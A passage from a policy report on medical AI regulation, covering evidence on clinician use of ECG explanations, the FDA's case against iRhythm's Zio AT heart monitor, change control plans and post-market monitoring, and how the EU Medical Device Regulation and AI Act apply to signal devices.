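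The explanations affected participants very differently, which is not visible in the averages. One participant agreed with the model 49% of the time before the explanations and 98% after, while another went from 97% to 69%. Some became more accurate and others less. Participants who called the explanations helpful tended to be the ones who improved, the opposite of what Nagendran and colleagues found with ratings. Nothing the researchers knew about a participant beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit, so a hospital could not limit explanations to the staff they would help.

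An explanation should also help users more than telling them how accurate the software is. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, a 2024 experiment with 121 participants, one group saw the model's performance figures, another saw the contribution of each input, and a third saw similar examples. All three groups found between 60% and 62% of the true infections, far more than people who used a standard scoring rule. The performance figures, which are the same for every patient, worked as well as either kind of explanation, and regulators already require makers to supply them.

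*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes a study that gave clinicians a mix of correct and incorrect recommendations. Participants who received explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. The review also found over-reliance in some studies, particularly where clinicians found an explanation very reassuring or were short of time, as they usually are in emergency departments and operating theatres.

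### The missing ECG experiment

Nobody seems to have published the experiment proposed earlier for Queen of Hearts, in which doctors would judge the same ECG alerts with and without a heat map.

In the closest study, *Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically grounded cardiomyopathy detection* (November 2026), six cardiologists looked for heart-muscle disease in ECGs, first unaided and then with a model's probability score and suggested diagnosis. Their average accuracy was 64.6% unaided and rose when they had the model's output. The model alone was 82.9% accurate. The study shows that cardiologists can benefit from ECG software that doesn't explain its output, but it doesn't show whether an explanation would have helped further.

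Evidence on what clinicians think of explanations is easier to find. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, a July 2026 review, reports that clinicians find heat maps and similar displays "somewhat helpful", mostly as reassurance, but seldom change how they manage patients because of them. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* reports interviews with 23 clinicians in England, who valued explanations but did not consider them essential if the system was accurate. In a 2026 survey of acute-care staff, *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% agreed that understanding how AI produces its outputs increases trust, and only 47% agreed that AI systems are reliable and accurate. It is reasonable to want to understand a system one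 doubts, but the survey recorded preferences and could not show that explanations would help the same people spot more errors.

The heat maps themselves may also be unreliable. *From signal to bedside* (Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman, 2026) discusses a study in which Arends and colleagues compared 12 ways of computing such maps for ECG models, using more than 1.5 million maps. Arends and colleagues concluded that current methods have limited reliability and called for caution where the stakes are high. An experiment on doctors would therefore have to specify which method it used, because a result for one kind of map might not hold for another.

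Doctors do overrule ECG software when they can read the trace themselves. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* covers 159,630 ECGs first read by a conventional program. Physicians changed about 30% of the readings. Those with less than 15 years' experience changed 25%, and those with 16 to 23 years changed 42%. The study could not determine whether each change was an improvement. It suggests that, for conditions with visible signs, a trained reader can already get from the trace part of what people want from an explanation. Alerts for a weak heart are different because there is no known sign to look for.

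### Should regulators require explanations?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made the best-known case against current explanation methods in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). Nicolson and colleagues quote the paper's alternative, "rigorous internal and external validation", as a more direct way to achieve the goals people set for explanations. External validation means testing the software on patients from places that supplied none of its training data.

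The argument applies strongly to the devices in the earlier sections. Viz HCM missed about four in ten women with the disease. A regulator learned this from a test that included enough women, and could not have learned it from explanations of individual results, however good. An explanation also leaves the hardest step to the doctor, who has to decide whether the highlighted feature is a sound reason for the prediction. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had the chance to make that judgment and did not benefit from it.

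Supporters of explanations can reply that validation measures average performance, while a doctor treats one patient. Software with excellent test results can still fail on a recording with a loose electrode or on a kind of patient the test left out, and only something specific to that patient could reveal the failure. This is a sound reason to want a warning but a weaker reason to want an explanation, because a signal-quality check, which the FDA already expects of many signal devices, would catch the loose electrode without needing a doctor to interpret a coloured patch.

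A second reply concerns over-reliance. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2025 ethics paper, reviews the concern that clinicians will treat an opaque system as an authority and abandon their own correct decisions, especially under pressure. The mammography experiment shows that this concern is justified, but *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, gives some reason to doubt that explanations reduce the problem. Participants saw both a heat map and the AI's decision. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, with a fall of 9.6 points among students. The study had no group without heat maps, so the heat maps may have limited the harm, but they did not prevent it.

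Cynthia Rudin, a Duke University computer scientist and co-author of the EEG study, argues in her 2019 paper *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* for models that people can interpret directly, instead of opaque models with or without explanations attached. Barnett and colleagues reason that methods for explaining a finished model only approximate what it does, and that different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The toy heart-attack model discussed earlier had this problem, since covering the ST segment and changing it slightly produced opposite heat maps. A model built to be readable has one explanation, its own calculation.

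The similar-cases model classified EEG patterns slightly more accurately than the opaque model, with an average AUC of 0.91 against 0.89, contrary to the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. But the similar-cases model started from the opaque model's trained settings, so the comparison was hardly a test of rival approaches, and most of its calculation is just as hard to read. The Hypotension Prediction Index has a formula about as readable as machine learning gets, but outsiders still could not check it because Edwards kept the details secret. A rule that favoured readable models would achieve little unless companies also had to disclose them.

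Experiments have not yet shown that readable models lead to better decisions than opaque ones of equal accuracy. Barnett and colleagues wrote that the FDA and the European Union had published requirements and guidelines calling for explainability. The FDA text they cite is a set of guiding principles, which do not bind manufacturers.

The strongest reason to require explanations may be that they help people find faults in a model, rather than help clinicians at the bedside. Nicolson and colleagues distinguish explanations for clinicians from those that developers use to find such faults. A reviewer with a few hundred explanations and no patient waiting could notice that a chest X-ray model keeps responding to bone density, even if a busy doctor with one image does not. Explanations are imperfect for this purpose too. Nicolson and colleagues cite work in which explanations failed to reveal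 that a model had learned a misleading shortcut. Explanations would therefore supplement testing on new patients, which should expose many of the same faults.

If a maker presents a heat map as a safety feature, the FDA could ask for evidence through special controls, which already require human factors testing for Viz HCM and Sepsis ImmunoScore. Viz.ai met that requirement with only 16 users. Nagendran and colleagues recruited 86 doctors for a computer-based test, and Jabbour and colleagues recruited more than 450 clinicians for an online test. A maker could run a similar test of its heat map before launch for far less than the cost of a clinical trial.

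## Zio AT and what is required after sale

A maker's test before launch can show how well software reads the recordings it receives. Zio AT, a wearable heart monitor sold by the San Francisco company iRhythm Technologies, failed because some recordings never reached its software. Doctors prescribe the monitor to adults with symptoms such as palpitations or fainting, whose heart rhythm may look normal during a ten-second ECG. After it went on sale, iRhythm received complaints about two patients who died while wearing it and whose dangerous rhythms had not been reported to their doctors in time.

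### From the patch to the doctor

The FDA's clearance documents describe a chain with several links:

1. The patient wears a patch on the chest for up to 14 days, and it records the ECG continuously.
2. If the system detects a possible arrhythmia (an abnormal rhythm), or the patient presses a button, the patch sends data to a small gateway device, which forwards it over the mobile network.
3. iRhythm's analysis software, called ZEUS, labels the beats and rhythms with a deep neural network.
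4. Technicians check and edit the labels. If the rhythm meets the criteria the doctor has chosen, the monitoring centre notifies the doctor.
5. After the wear period, the patient returns the patch, and the centre analyses the whole recording for a final report.

Technicians review the model's output before it reaches the doctor. The FDA's summary of an earlier version, as reproduced by Innolitics, says the prescribing clinician does not use the software's output directly. In November 2023 the FDA created a product code for "outpatient cardiac telemetry" and assigned Zio AT to it. The code's definition includes this arrangement, referring to a round-the-clock staffed analysis centre and review by a qualified person. iRhythm warned investors in its 2025 annual report that regulators might interpret the definition as making the centre's work part of the device.

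### The alerts that stopped

iRhythm had limited how much each patch could send. According to the FDA's *Warning Letter* (2023), a patch could transmit 100 events triggered by the patient and 500 detected automatically. After that it kept recording, but the doctor would learn of any further events of that type only from the final report.

A limit of 500 events over 14 days averages about 36 a day. A patient whose patch sent 100 a day would reach it on the fifth day and have no automatic alerts for the remaining nine. The limit therefore most affected patients with the most frequent episodes, who often had the greatest need for monitoring. iRhythm expected patches to reach the limit only rarely, but complaints showed that it happened more often.

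FDA inspectors visited the company's site in Cypress, California, in July and August 2022. They counted 28 complaints since June 2019 about episodes that were serious enough to require a call to the doctor but went unreported because of the limit (FDA (2022)). In one, the patient's heart went into ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, then into fibrillation, in which the heart pumps no blood, and then stopped. The doctor had asked to be notified immediately of such rhythms but was notified eight days later. Another patient died after a complete block of the heart's electrical signal. A third had 32 minutes of ventricular tachycardia and lost consciousness, and the doctor heard about it a week later.

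It is unclear whether a working alert would have saved either patient who died. Fibrillation kills within minutes, before a phone call to a clinic could help, though an earlier arrhythmia might have given a useful warning. The inspectors called the monitor a contributing factor in the first death, but their observations are not a final FDA finding.

iRhythm also held back data when a patient's registration was incomplete, so the patch recorded and transmitted but nobody could read the result. Some reports waited for billing or insurance details, even though the company already had information about the patient. The FDA found that iRhythm had known about the registration problem since 2017 and about the transmission limit since at least 2019.

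### Model, system or labelling

The FDA did not find that the neural network had misread the ECGs in these cases. Most of the faults lay elsewhere:

| Fault | Where it lay | What could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Transmissions stopped at the limit | Device design | Tests on patients with frequent episodes |
| Data waited for registration | Company procedures | A daily count of unread recordings |
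| An earlier patient's data stayed on reused circuit boards, and could use up the new patient's allowance | Manufacturing | A check that the memory was empty |
| Nobody told doctors or patients about the limit beforehand | Labelling | A comparison of the instructions with the design |
| iRhythm adjusted the detection algorithm in 2019 without a new submission | Model | Clinical test data on the new version |

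The labelling made the design fault worse. Doctors received a small alert on the report when a patch neared or reached the limit, with no explanation of what it meant or what to do. Patients received no notice. Their manual told them that a patch and gateway in working order "do not flash or make noise", so a patient whose alerts had stopped had reason to think the monitor was working.

An explanation of results, such as a heat map, would not have exposed any of this, because the doctor had no result to explain. iRhythm needed to be transparent about the device, with a sentence in the manual and a clear warning when a patch came close to the limit. Explanations might have helped iRhythm's engineers, though. If interference was setting off many false triggers, examining what had triggered a few hundred transmissions could have shown them what was using up the allowance. The FDA doesn't say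 whether interference was the cause.

iRhythm had a better check available, because it analysed every returned patch in full. For each patient it could have compared the serious episodes in the final report with the notifications it had sent during the wear period. Any episode on the first list but not the second was a missed alert. Makers of weak-heart software have no such record, since people without an alert seldom get a heart scan.

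### The duties that follow clearance

The FDA's clearance letters list duties that a maker still has after clearance, whether or not its device contains AI. The agency accused iRhythm of breaching several of them.

A maker must report to the FDA within 30 calendar days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to one if it happened again. iRhythm learned of both deaths on 25 October 2021. The FDA received the reports eleven and thirteen months later, on 24 September and 3 December 2022, both after the inspection. When iRhythm went back over 999,328 complaints from about three and a half years, it found 13 reportable events. The FDA named two more that the company had missed.

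Makers must also tell the FDA when they correct or withdraw a product to reduce a health risk. A recall can leave the product on the market. *FDA recall Z-0183-2023* records that iRhythm updated the Zio AT clinical manual and a pamphlet to disclose the transmission limits and the registration delay. The FDA put this recall in class II, its middle category, which it uses when serious harm is unlikely or any harm is temporary or reversible. That seems at odds with the agency's statement in the warning letter that the same malfunction was likely to cause or contribute to death or serious injury if it recurred. RegDataLab's *Z-0183-2023 Class II Ongoing* gives 28 September 2022 as the start of the recall, while the FDA dates a recall over the registration delay to 1 September.

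The quality-system rules govern how a company designs and makes its devices, handles complaints and corrects faults. iRhythm's procedure called for an investigation when complaints showed a critical problem or a worsening trend, but the company did not open one for the transmission limit until after the inspection. iRhythm argued that the limit was a design limitation, not a defect. The FDA replied that a limit patients reach more often than intended is a defect. The FDA also found that an arithmetic error in one of the company's hazard assessments had changed a medium risk to a low one. Since February 2026 the rules have largely followed ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers, but companies must still investigate and correct faults.

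A maker also needs a new 510(k) clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. The FDA had cleared Zio AT for long-term monitoring of patients who were not in critical care. iRhythm advertised "near real-time monitoring" for "high-risk patients", which the FDA treated as a new use. iRhythm offered to drop "high-risk" and use the phrase "near real time cardiac event monitoring", but the FDA rejected the new wording because it still implied timely warnings of life-threatening rhythms.

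The dispute over the 2019 algorithm change matters more for machine learning. iRhythm had adjusted the algorithm using available data and concluded that the change would not significantly affect any clinical outcome. The FDA replied that the change could cause missed or incorrect detections, and that only clinical data could show otherwise. The maker decides first whether a change is significant, and the FDA may not see that decision until it inspects, which in this case was almost three years after the change.

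### Where the case stands

iRhythm kept selling Zio AT throughout. In October 2024 the FDA cleared two submissions, nine days apart. The first covered changes since the original clearance, including a move from a 2G to an LTE mobile connection, and the second covered further design changes and updated labelling. iRhythm performed no clinical testing for either, and neither public summary mentions the transmission limit, so a hospital cannot learn from them whether it still applies. The monitor is still not intended for critical care patients.

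By then the company was rebuilding its whole quality system, and its regulatory and quality staff had grown from 20 to more than 100 in two years, MedTech Dive reported. New inspections in 2024 led to another disagreement, over whether skin irritation from the patch had to be reported, according to BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'Irhythm Technologies Inc.'*. The company has also received federal subpoenas, including a 2021 grand jury subpoena about its communications with the FDA (edgar.tools' *Commitments and Contingencies*).

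In late 2025 iRhythm told investors that it had carried out its remediation plan and that an independent audit was under way, according to *iRhythm at Wolfe Research*. The warning letter was still outstanding when StockStory covered the company's second-quarter 2026 results in *The Top 5 Analyst Questions From iRhythm's Q2 Earnings Call*, and the FDA does not appear to have since announced that it is closed. iRhythm has again postponed its submission for Zio AT's successor, now to 2027 (Lincoln, 2026, *What iRhythm Technologies (IRTC) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*).

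In May 2026 the FDA also cleared a new version of the ZEUS analysis software, with an updated neural network for the final report. The network still labels ventricular fibrillation and complete heart block, but under the new indications the software is not intended to detect or give notice of life-threatening arrhythmias. The stated purpose now matches what the monitoring service can reliably do, but this helps only if doctors know about it when they choose a monitor. The public summary lists the standards used in testing but reports no clinical testing and gives no accuracy figures for the new network. That is surprisingly little, given that the FDA had objected to an untested algorithm change three years earlier.

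### Permission in advance: the change control plan

Makers of machine-learning software have good reasons to retrain it, but submitting a new 510(k) for every version would be slow. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise predetermined change control plans, which let makers carry out the listed changes without a new submission for each. The FDA explains what a plan should contain in its guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which it reissued in August 2025.

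Imagine that a company has clearance for software that finds a weak heart on ECGs from two brands of machine, and wants to add a third brand. Its plan would have three parts:

- A description of the modifications. The company will retrain the model with ECGs from the third brand. The purpose, the patients and the kind of output stay the same.
- A modification protocol. The company sets out how it will collect the new ECGs and keep test patients apart from training patients, how it will retrain the model, which results the new version must achieve, and how it will release the update and tell users. It might require a sensitivity of at least 80% on each brand, for example, and no loss of specificity.
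- An impact assessment. Retraining could improve results on the new machines and worsen them on the old ones. The company weighs these benefits and risks and shows how its tests would catch the problem.

If the retrained model passes, the company documents the result, updates the labelling and releases the model. If sensitivity on one of the old brands falls to 76%, the company cannot release the model under the plan. It also could not use the plan to start selling the software for children or to turn a notification into a diagnosis. A company that departs from its plan without a new clearance is in the same position as iRhythm after 2019.

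If a plan allowed each version to score up to two percentage points below the one it replaced, software that began with a sensitivity of 85% could fall to 75% after five updates, all of which passed. Comparing each version with the one the FDA authorised prevents this cumulative decline. Anumana's plan, described earlier, avoids it more simply by not letting sensitivity or specificity fall at all.

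Had the law existed in 2019, a plan could in principle have covered an adjustment like the one iRhythm made that year, and would have required the company to state beforehand what evidence would count as success. But a plan covers only changes the maker intends, and nobody had planned for patches to run out of transmissions. The FDA's database entry for the 2026 ZEUS clearance shows no authorised plan (FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026)), so iRhythm must still decide case by case whether a change to the network needs a new submission.

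### How often faults come to light

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, had been recalled a total of 182 times. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and recalls were more common among devices without reported clinical validation.

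These figures understate the problem by an unknown amount, because a recall usually begins when a company investigates complaints about its own product. Zio AT had no recall over its transmission limit from 2019 until the inspectors arrived.

Adverse-event reports have a similar weakness. *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports* (Handley et al., 2024) examined 429 reports about AI devices. The AI was possibly involved in a quarter of the events, and another third of the reports contained too little information to tell. The reporting form works better for a broken part than for a model that has become slightly less accurate, because no single patient's case can show a fall in average accuracy.

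When the cause of a safety event is clear, it often lies outside the model. Lyell and colleagues (2023), in *More than Algorithms*, examined 266 safety events involving machine-learning devices and found that most were problems with the data reaching the software. User errors were much rarer but about four times as likely to lead to harm.

### The draft guidance on a device's whole life

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, that would ask makers to look for such problems themselves. In October 2026 it was still a draft, and the agency listed finishing it as a priority for the coming year. The final version will be a recommendation, not a requirement.

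The FDA wants makers to tell users that a device contains AI and what the AI does. The labelling should describe the device's inputs and outputs, the data used for development and testing, its accuracy overall and in important groups of patients, its known limitations, and how the maker will monitor and update it. The agency suggests a model card, a short standard summary of these facts, and includes an example. A model card for Viz HCM could have put the device's lower sensitivity in women on the first page, but it would not have explained individual results.

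A model can get worse without anyone changing it, for example when a hospital buys new ECG machines, begins to treat older patients or connects the software to a different record system. The FDA's draft recommends that makers collect data to detect such changes, look for their causes, plan how to correct them and tell users what they find. It also says that a maker relying on monitoring to control a risk should describe its plan in the submission. The special controls for Viz HCM and its successors require no post-market study, so this advice would be new for those devices.

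Monitoring is difficult. Suppose software with the sensitivity and specificity of Anumana's first cleared product is used on 10,000 people, 300 of whom have a weak heart, and a new type of ECG machine then halves the software's sensitivity.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weak hearts flagged | 254 | 127 |
| Weak hearts missed | 46 | 173 |
| False alerts | 1,591 | 1,591 |
| All alerts | 1,845 | 1,718 |
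| Positive predictive value | 14% | 7% |

The software now misses nearly four times as many patients, but alerts fall by only 7%, which a clinic would hardly notice. A maker that only counted alerts would probably miss the failure, while one that also collected follow-up scan results would see the share of correct alerts halve. Somebody would have to scan a sample of people without an alert to measure the missed cases directly.

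On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment, due by 1 December, on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It asked which measures and data sources hospitals and manufacturers already use, what should trigger a closer look, and how clinicians' use of a device affects its results.

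## Europe: medical device law and the AI Act

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires makers of all medical devices to look for problems after sale, whereas the FDA's draft guidance on AI devices would only recommend it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also requires software to help its users interpret results, but those rules won't apply to medical devices until August 2028. Powerful Medical's heart-attack detector, Queen of Hearts, has been through both the EU and US systems, going on sale in Europe before the FDA authorised it.

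### How a signal device gets a CE mark

Europe has no equivalent of the FDA for medical devices. The maker declares that its device meets the Regulation and puts the CE mark on it. For all but the lowest-risk devices, it first needs a certificate from a notified body, a testing and certification organisation that national authorities designate and supervise. Roughly fifty notified bodies cover medical devices, and most are private companies. The maker chooses one and pays its fees.

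How closely the notified body looks depends on the device's risk class. The Regulation has one classification rule for software, known as Rule 11:

| What the software is for | Class |
|---|---|
| Informing decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| The same, if those decisions could lead to surgery or a serious decline in health | IIb |
| The same, if they could lead to death or an irreversible decline | III |
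| Monitoring a bodily process | IIa |
| Monitoring a vital sign whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger | IIb |
| Anything else | I |

Software that warns of falling blood pressure during surgery fits the fifth row. ECG alerts are harder to place, because almost any missed heart disease could eventually kill. Under official guidance on the rule, an app that analyses heartbeats and informs a physician is in class IIb, while software that reads scans to guide treatment of an acute stroke is in class III. A heart-attack detector resembles both, since it analyses heart signals and can guide emergency treatment.

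The notified body audits the maker's quality system and reviews the technical documentation for every class III device, but only for a sample of the maker's class IIa and IIb devices. A certificate lasts at most five years, and the auditors return at least once a year.

The documentation has to include a clinical evaluation, in which the maker reviews the evidence that the device is safe and does what the maker says it does. For software, official guidance breaks this into three questions, which for weak-heart software would be:

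- Do ECG changes really go along with a low ejection fraction?
- Does the program compute its output correctly and reliably from the recording?
- Does the output agree with the heart scan in the patients the software is meant for?

The maker may use its own studies, published research, or data on an equivalent device as evidence. The last option resembles the American 510(k) route, except that the maker must show that it has sufficient access to the other device's data, which competitors rarely grant.

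The Regulation requires a clinical benefit to patients but does not require a trial of whether alerts change care. Its definition of benefit includes outcomes related to diagnosis, so accuracy can be enough. Unlike the FDA's special controls for Viz HCM, the Regulation sets no minimum number of test sites and names no patient groups whose results the maker must report. Its general requirements cover both ECG software and hip implants, and the notified body judges what satisfies them in each case.

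### The duties after sale

Every maker must have a plan for collecting and reviewing data on the device in use. The plan must include clinical follow-up, meaning the collection of new clinical data after launch, or justify omitting it. Makers of class IIb and III devices must update a safety report at least once a year, and makers of class IIa devices at least every two years.

Europe's deadlines for reporting harm are shorter than the FDA's 30 calendar days. A maker has 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died or suffered an unexpected serious decline, and 2 if there is a serious threat to public health. It must also report a significant rise in the number or severity of lesser incidents. This last requirement could catch a fault like the one in Zio AT, where each late alert might have looked minor by itself. But iRhythm had maintained that its transmission limit was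 a design limitation and not a defect, and a European maker that took the same view might never count late alerts as incidents.

Clinical follow-up could be the strongest of these tools for machine learning, because the plan could include heart scans for a sample of patients the device did not flag. The Regulation leaves it to the maker to propose such scans and to the notified body to insist on them.

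### What the Regulation asks makers to tell users

Annex I of the Regulation lists what the instructions for use must contain. For a signal device, the main items are the intended purpose, patients and users, the expected clinical benefits, the device's performance, its remaining risks and related warnings, and the hardware and network it needs. If the device diagnoses or measures, the maker must also state the limits of its accuracy. A separate article forbids claims that mislead users about what a device does or how well it performs, which would cover a heat map advertised as a safeguard without evidence.

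The Regulation, adopted in 2017, does not require an explanation of an individual result and has no rules specific to machine learning. In this report's terms, it requires transparency about the device and some guidance on use. These requirements are similar to the FDA's for Viz HCM but less detailed. They leave manufacturers a good deal of latitude, and Powerful Medical's European instructions, for example, omit subgroup figures.

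### Which devices the AI Act covers

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6(1), AI is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by a law listed in Annex I, and if that law requires an outside assessment. The Medical Device Regulation, one of those laws, requires a notified body to assess software that reads ECGs to inform a diagnosis, so that software is high-risk. Class I software doesn't need this assessment, so it is not high-risk under Article 6(1).

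The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), joint guidance from national device authorities and the EU's AI Board, explains how the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act fit together. A high-risk label under the AI Act does not move a device into a higher class under the Medical Device Regulation, according to *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), an explainer by the consultancy OpenRegulatory. Makers can build the AI Act's requirements into their existing quality system, technical file and monitoring, as long as they still meet both laws in full. *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the guidance also covers predetermined changes. If the maker of a system that keeps learning describes future changes at the first assessment, the Act does not require a new assessment for them. The FDA's change control plans work in much the same way. The guidance is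 not binding, and it predates the 2026 amendments.

### Article 13: enabling users to interpret the output

Article 13 is the closest European law comes to requiring explanations from signal devices. Makers must design high-risk systems so that their operation is "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". A deployer is whoever uses the system professionally, such as a hospital. The instructions must give the system's accuracy and the circumstances that affect it. Several other items come with a qualifier:

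- "where applicable", the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output;
- "when appropriate", its performance for particular groups of people;
- "when appropriate", relevant information about the training and test data;
- "where applicable", information that helps deployers interpret the output.

Lawyers can read the Act's transparency duty in two ways. On the demanding reading, the duty covers a device's design as well as its paperwork, and a network that nobody can inspect is not transparent in its operation if it reports only "risk detected". Under the Act's recitals, deployers should be able to understand how the system works, which lends this reading some support. On the modest reading, a cardiologist can interpret an alert if she knows that 14 in 100 such alerts are correct and which test comes next. The item on explaining the output would then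 require a maker to describe an explanation feature if the device has one, but not to build one.

The modest reading fits the text better. The article requires an "appropriate type and degree of transparency", and "where applicable" would be odd wording for a requirement that applied to every system. This reading also fits the experiments described earlier, in which accuracy figures sometimes helped people as much as explanations did. But no court has ruled on the question, and technical standards and notified bodies will probably settle it in practice.

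Even under the modest reading, Article 13 could improve what hospitals learn about devices. It would give a notified body grounds to ask Powerful Medical for the missing figures on Black patients. Asking about the test data for the Hypotension Prediction Index might have revealed the rule Edwards used to select non-hypotensive examples.

### Article 14: human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account when interpreting output, so a heat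 map could help meet the requirement but is not mandatory.

The FDA has addressed over-reliance one device type at a time, whereas the AI Act addresses it in law for every high-risk system. But the Act requires awareness of the problem and, as with the clinicians in Viz.ai's study, awareness shows little about what people will do. A maker might satisfy Article 14 with a warning and some training material, and the article doesn't require it to test whether users then catch more wrong results.

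### Article 86: a right that mostly passes medical devices by

Article 86, the only provision of the Act with "explanation" in its title, gives a right to explanation to the person affected by a decision, who in a hospital is the patient (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 86 AI Act Right to explanation of individual decision-making*). It covers decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of a high-risk system "listed in Annex III", if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

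Medical devices are high-risk under the AI Act because of Annex I. The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing. A patient whose cardiologist acted on an alert for a weak heart therefore has no such right. The 2026 amendments did not change Article 86.

The two lists overlap in places. Annex III includes systems for triaging patients in emergency healthcare, and a hospital could use a heart-attack detector to decide who goes to the catheterisation laboratory first. Whether that makes the detector a triage system probably depends on the purpose its maker states. The amended Act provides for some overlap by requiring the maker of a product in both categories to follow the assessment procedure of the product law.

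If a patient did have the right, the hospital would have to give "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. It could answer that the software found no blocked artery and that the doctor relied on this and a normal blood test. It would not have to say what in the ECG led to the software's result.

Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already grants such a right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, takes this to mean the EU's data protection law, which entitles people to information about the logic of solely automated decisions. That rule normally does not cover cases where a doctor reads the ECG and decides for herself. However, in a 2023 judgment on the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can itself count as the decision if the recipient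 relies heavily on it. The rule might therefore apply to a hospital whose staff nearly always follow the software.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The Act's rules for high-risk products were due to apply from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, mainly because the technical standards that makers would use to show compliance were late. Parliament approved an amended version by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The result, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. These are the dates that matter for signal devices:

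| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on applying the AI Act alongside product laws |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission acts that limit duplicate duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to the uses in Annex III |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules, including Articles 13 and 14, apply to medical devices |
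| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older systems intended for public authorities |

A maker that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before 2 August 2028 can also keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. The law firm Cooley (2026) points out that this exemption applies to the type and model, so it also covers units made years later. Queen of Hearts could therefore stay on the European market indefinitely without having to satisfy Article 13.

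How long that lasts depends on whether retraining a neural network counts as a significant change, which the amendments do not specify. iRhythm and the FDA disagreed over much the same question after the company adjusted its algorithm in 2019. If Europe treated retraining as a significant change, makers would have a reason not to update ageing models, which is not the aim.

Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not their design changes. Many European hospitals are public bodies, but the Act contains no general definition of "public authority". If these hospitals count as public authorities, the concession for older devices will end for much of the market in 2030.

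The European Union has told the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where product laws already protect people as well as the AI Act does. The Commission may limit duplicate duties there, including those in Articles 13 and 14, and this may matter more than any delay. The Commission could easily find the Medical Device Regulation equivalent on warnings and intended purpose. Equivalence would be harder to find for helping users interpret an output, since the Regulation has no such requirement. The Commission could decide either way on over-reliance, because the Regulation obliges makers to reduce the risk of use errors, and blind trust in an alert might count as one.

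Notified bodies will also have to show that they understand the technology. The amendments add a list of codes for the kinds of AI a body is competent to assess, with a separate code for systems that process signal and audio data, so a body with experience only of image software should not automatically be able to certify an ECG network.

### Whether devices will leave the AI Act's direct rules

Medical device law is in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, and the laws in that section apply together with the Act's requirements. Those requirements do not apply directly to products under Section B. EU lawmakers are instead supposed to write equivalent ones into the product laws over time.

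In March 2026 Parliament voted to move every law in Section A, including those on medical devices, to Section B, as IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* (2026) describes. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to keep both sets of duties. The Council prevailed, as the device industry's trade association, MedTech Europe, acknowledges, and only the machinery law moved to Section B.

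The industry's next chance is the revision of the Medical Device Regulation, which the Commission proposed on 16 December 2025. Amand-Eeckhout (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, reports that an evaluation had found that the current rules cause unnecessary costs, bottlenecks and delays in getting devices to patients. The proposal would make device law the primary framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025) shows that the proposal covers the AI Act's list of product laws as well as the device rules.

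Parliament's health committee voted on the revision on 3 December 2026. It largely kept the Commission's proposal but made some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The same day TÜV-Verband (2026), the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, objected that exceptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could put patients at risk. Some of those companies are notified bodies and earn fees from the checks, so the association has a financial interest. Parliament and the Council must still agree on a single text, and until they do, medical devices remain in Section A with the August 2028 date.

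If the exemption passes, it would remove a possible duty to supply heat maps, which the evidence suggests would be little loss to patients. Losing the Act's rules on representative training and test data and on reporting accuracy for particular groups would be more serious, because the Medical Device Regulation has nothing as specific. The effect would depend largely on whether lawmakers wrote equivalent rules into device law, as they have told the Commission to do for machinery by August 2028.

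### One heart-attack detector under two systems

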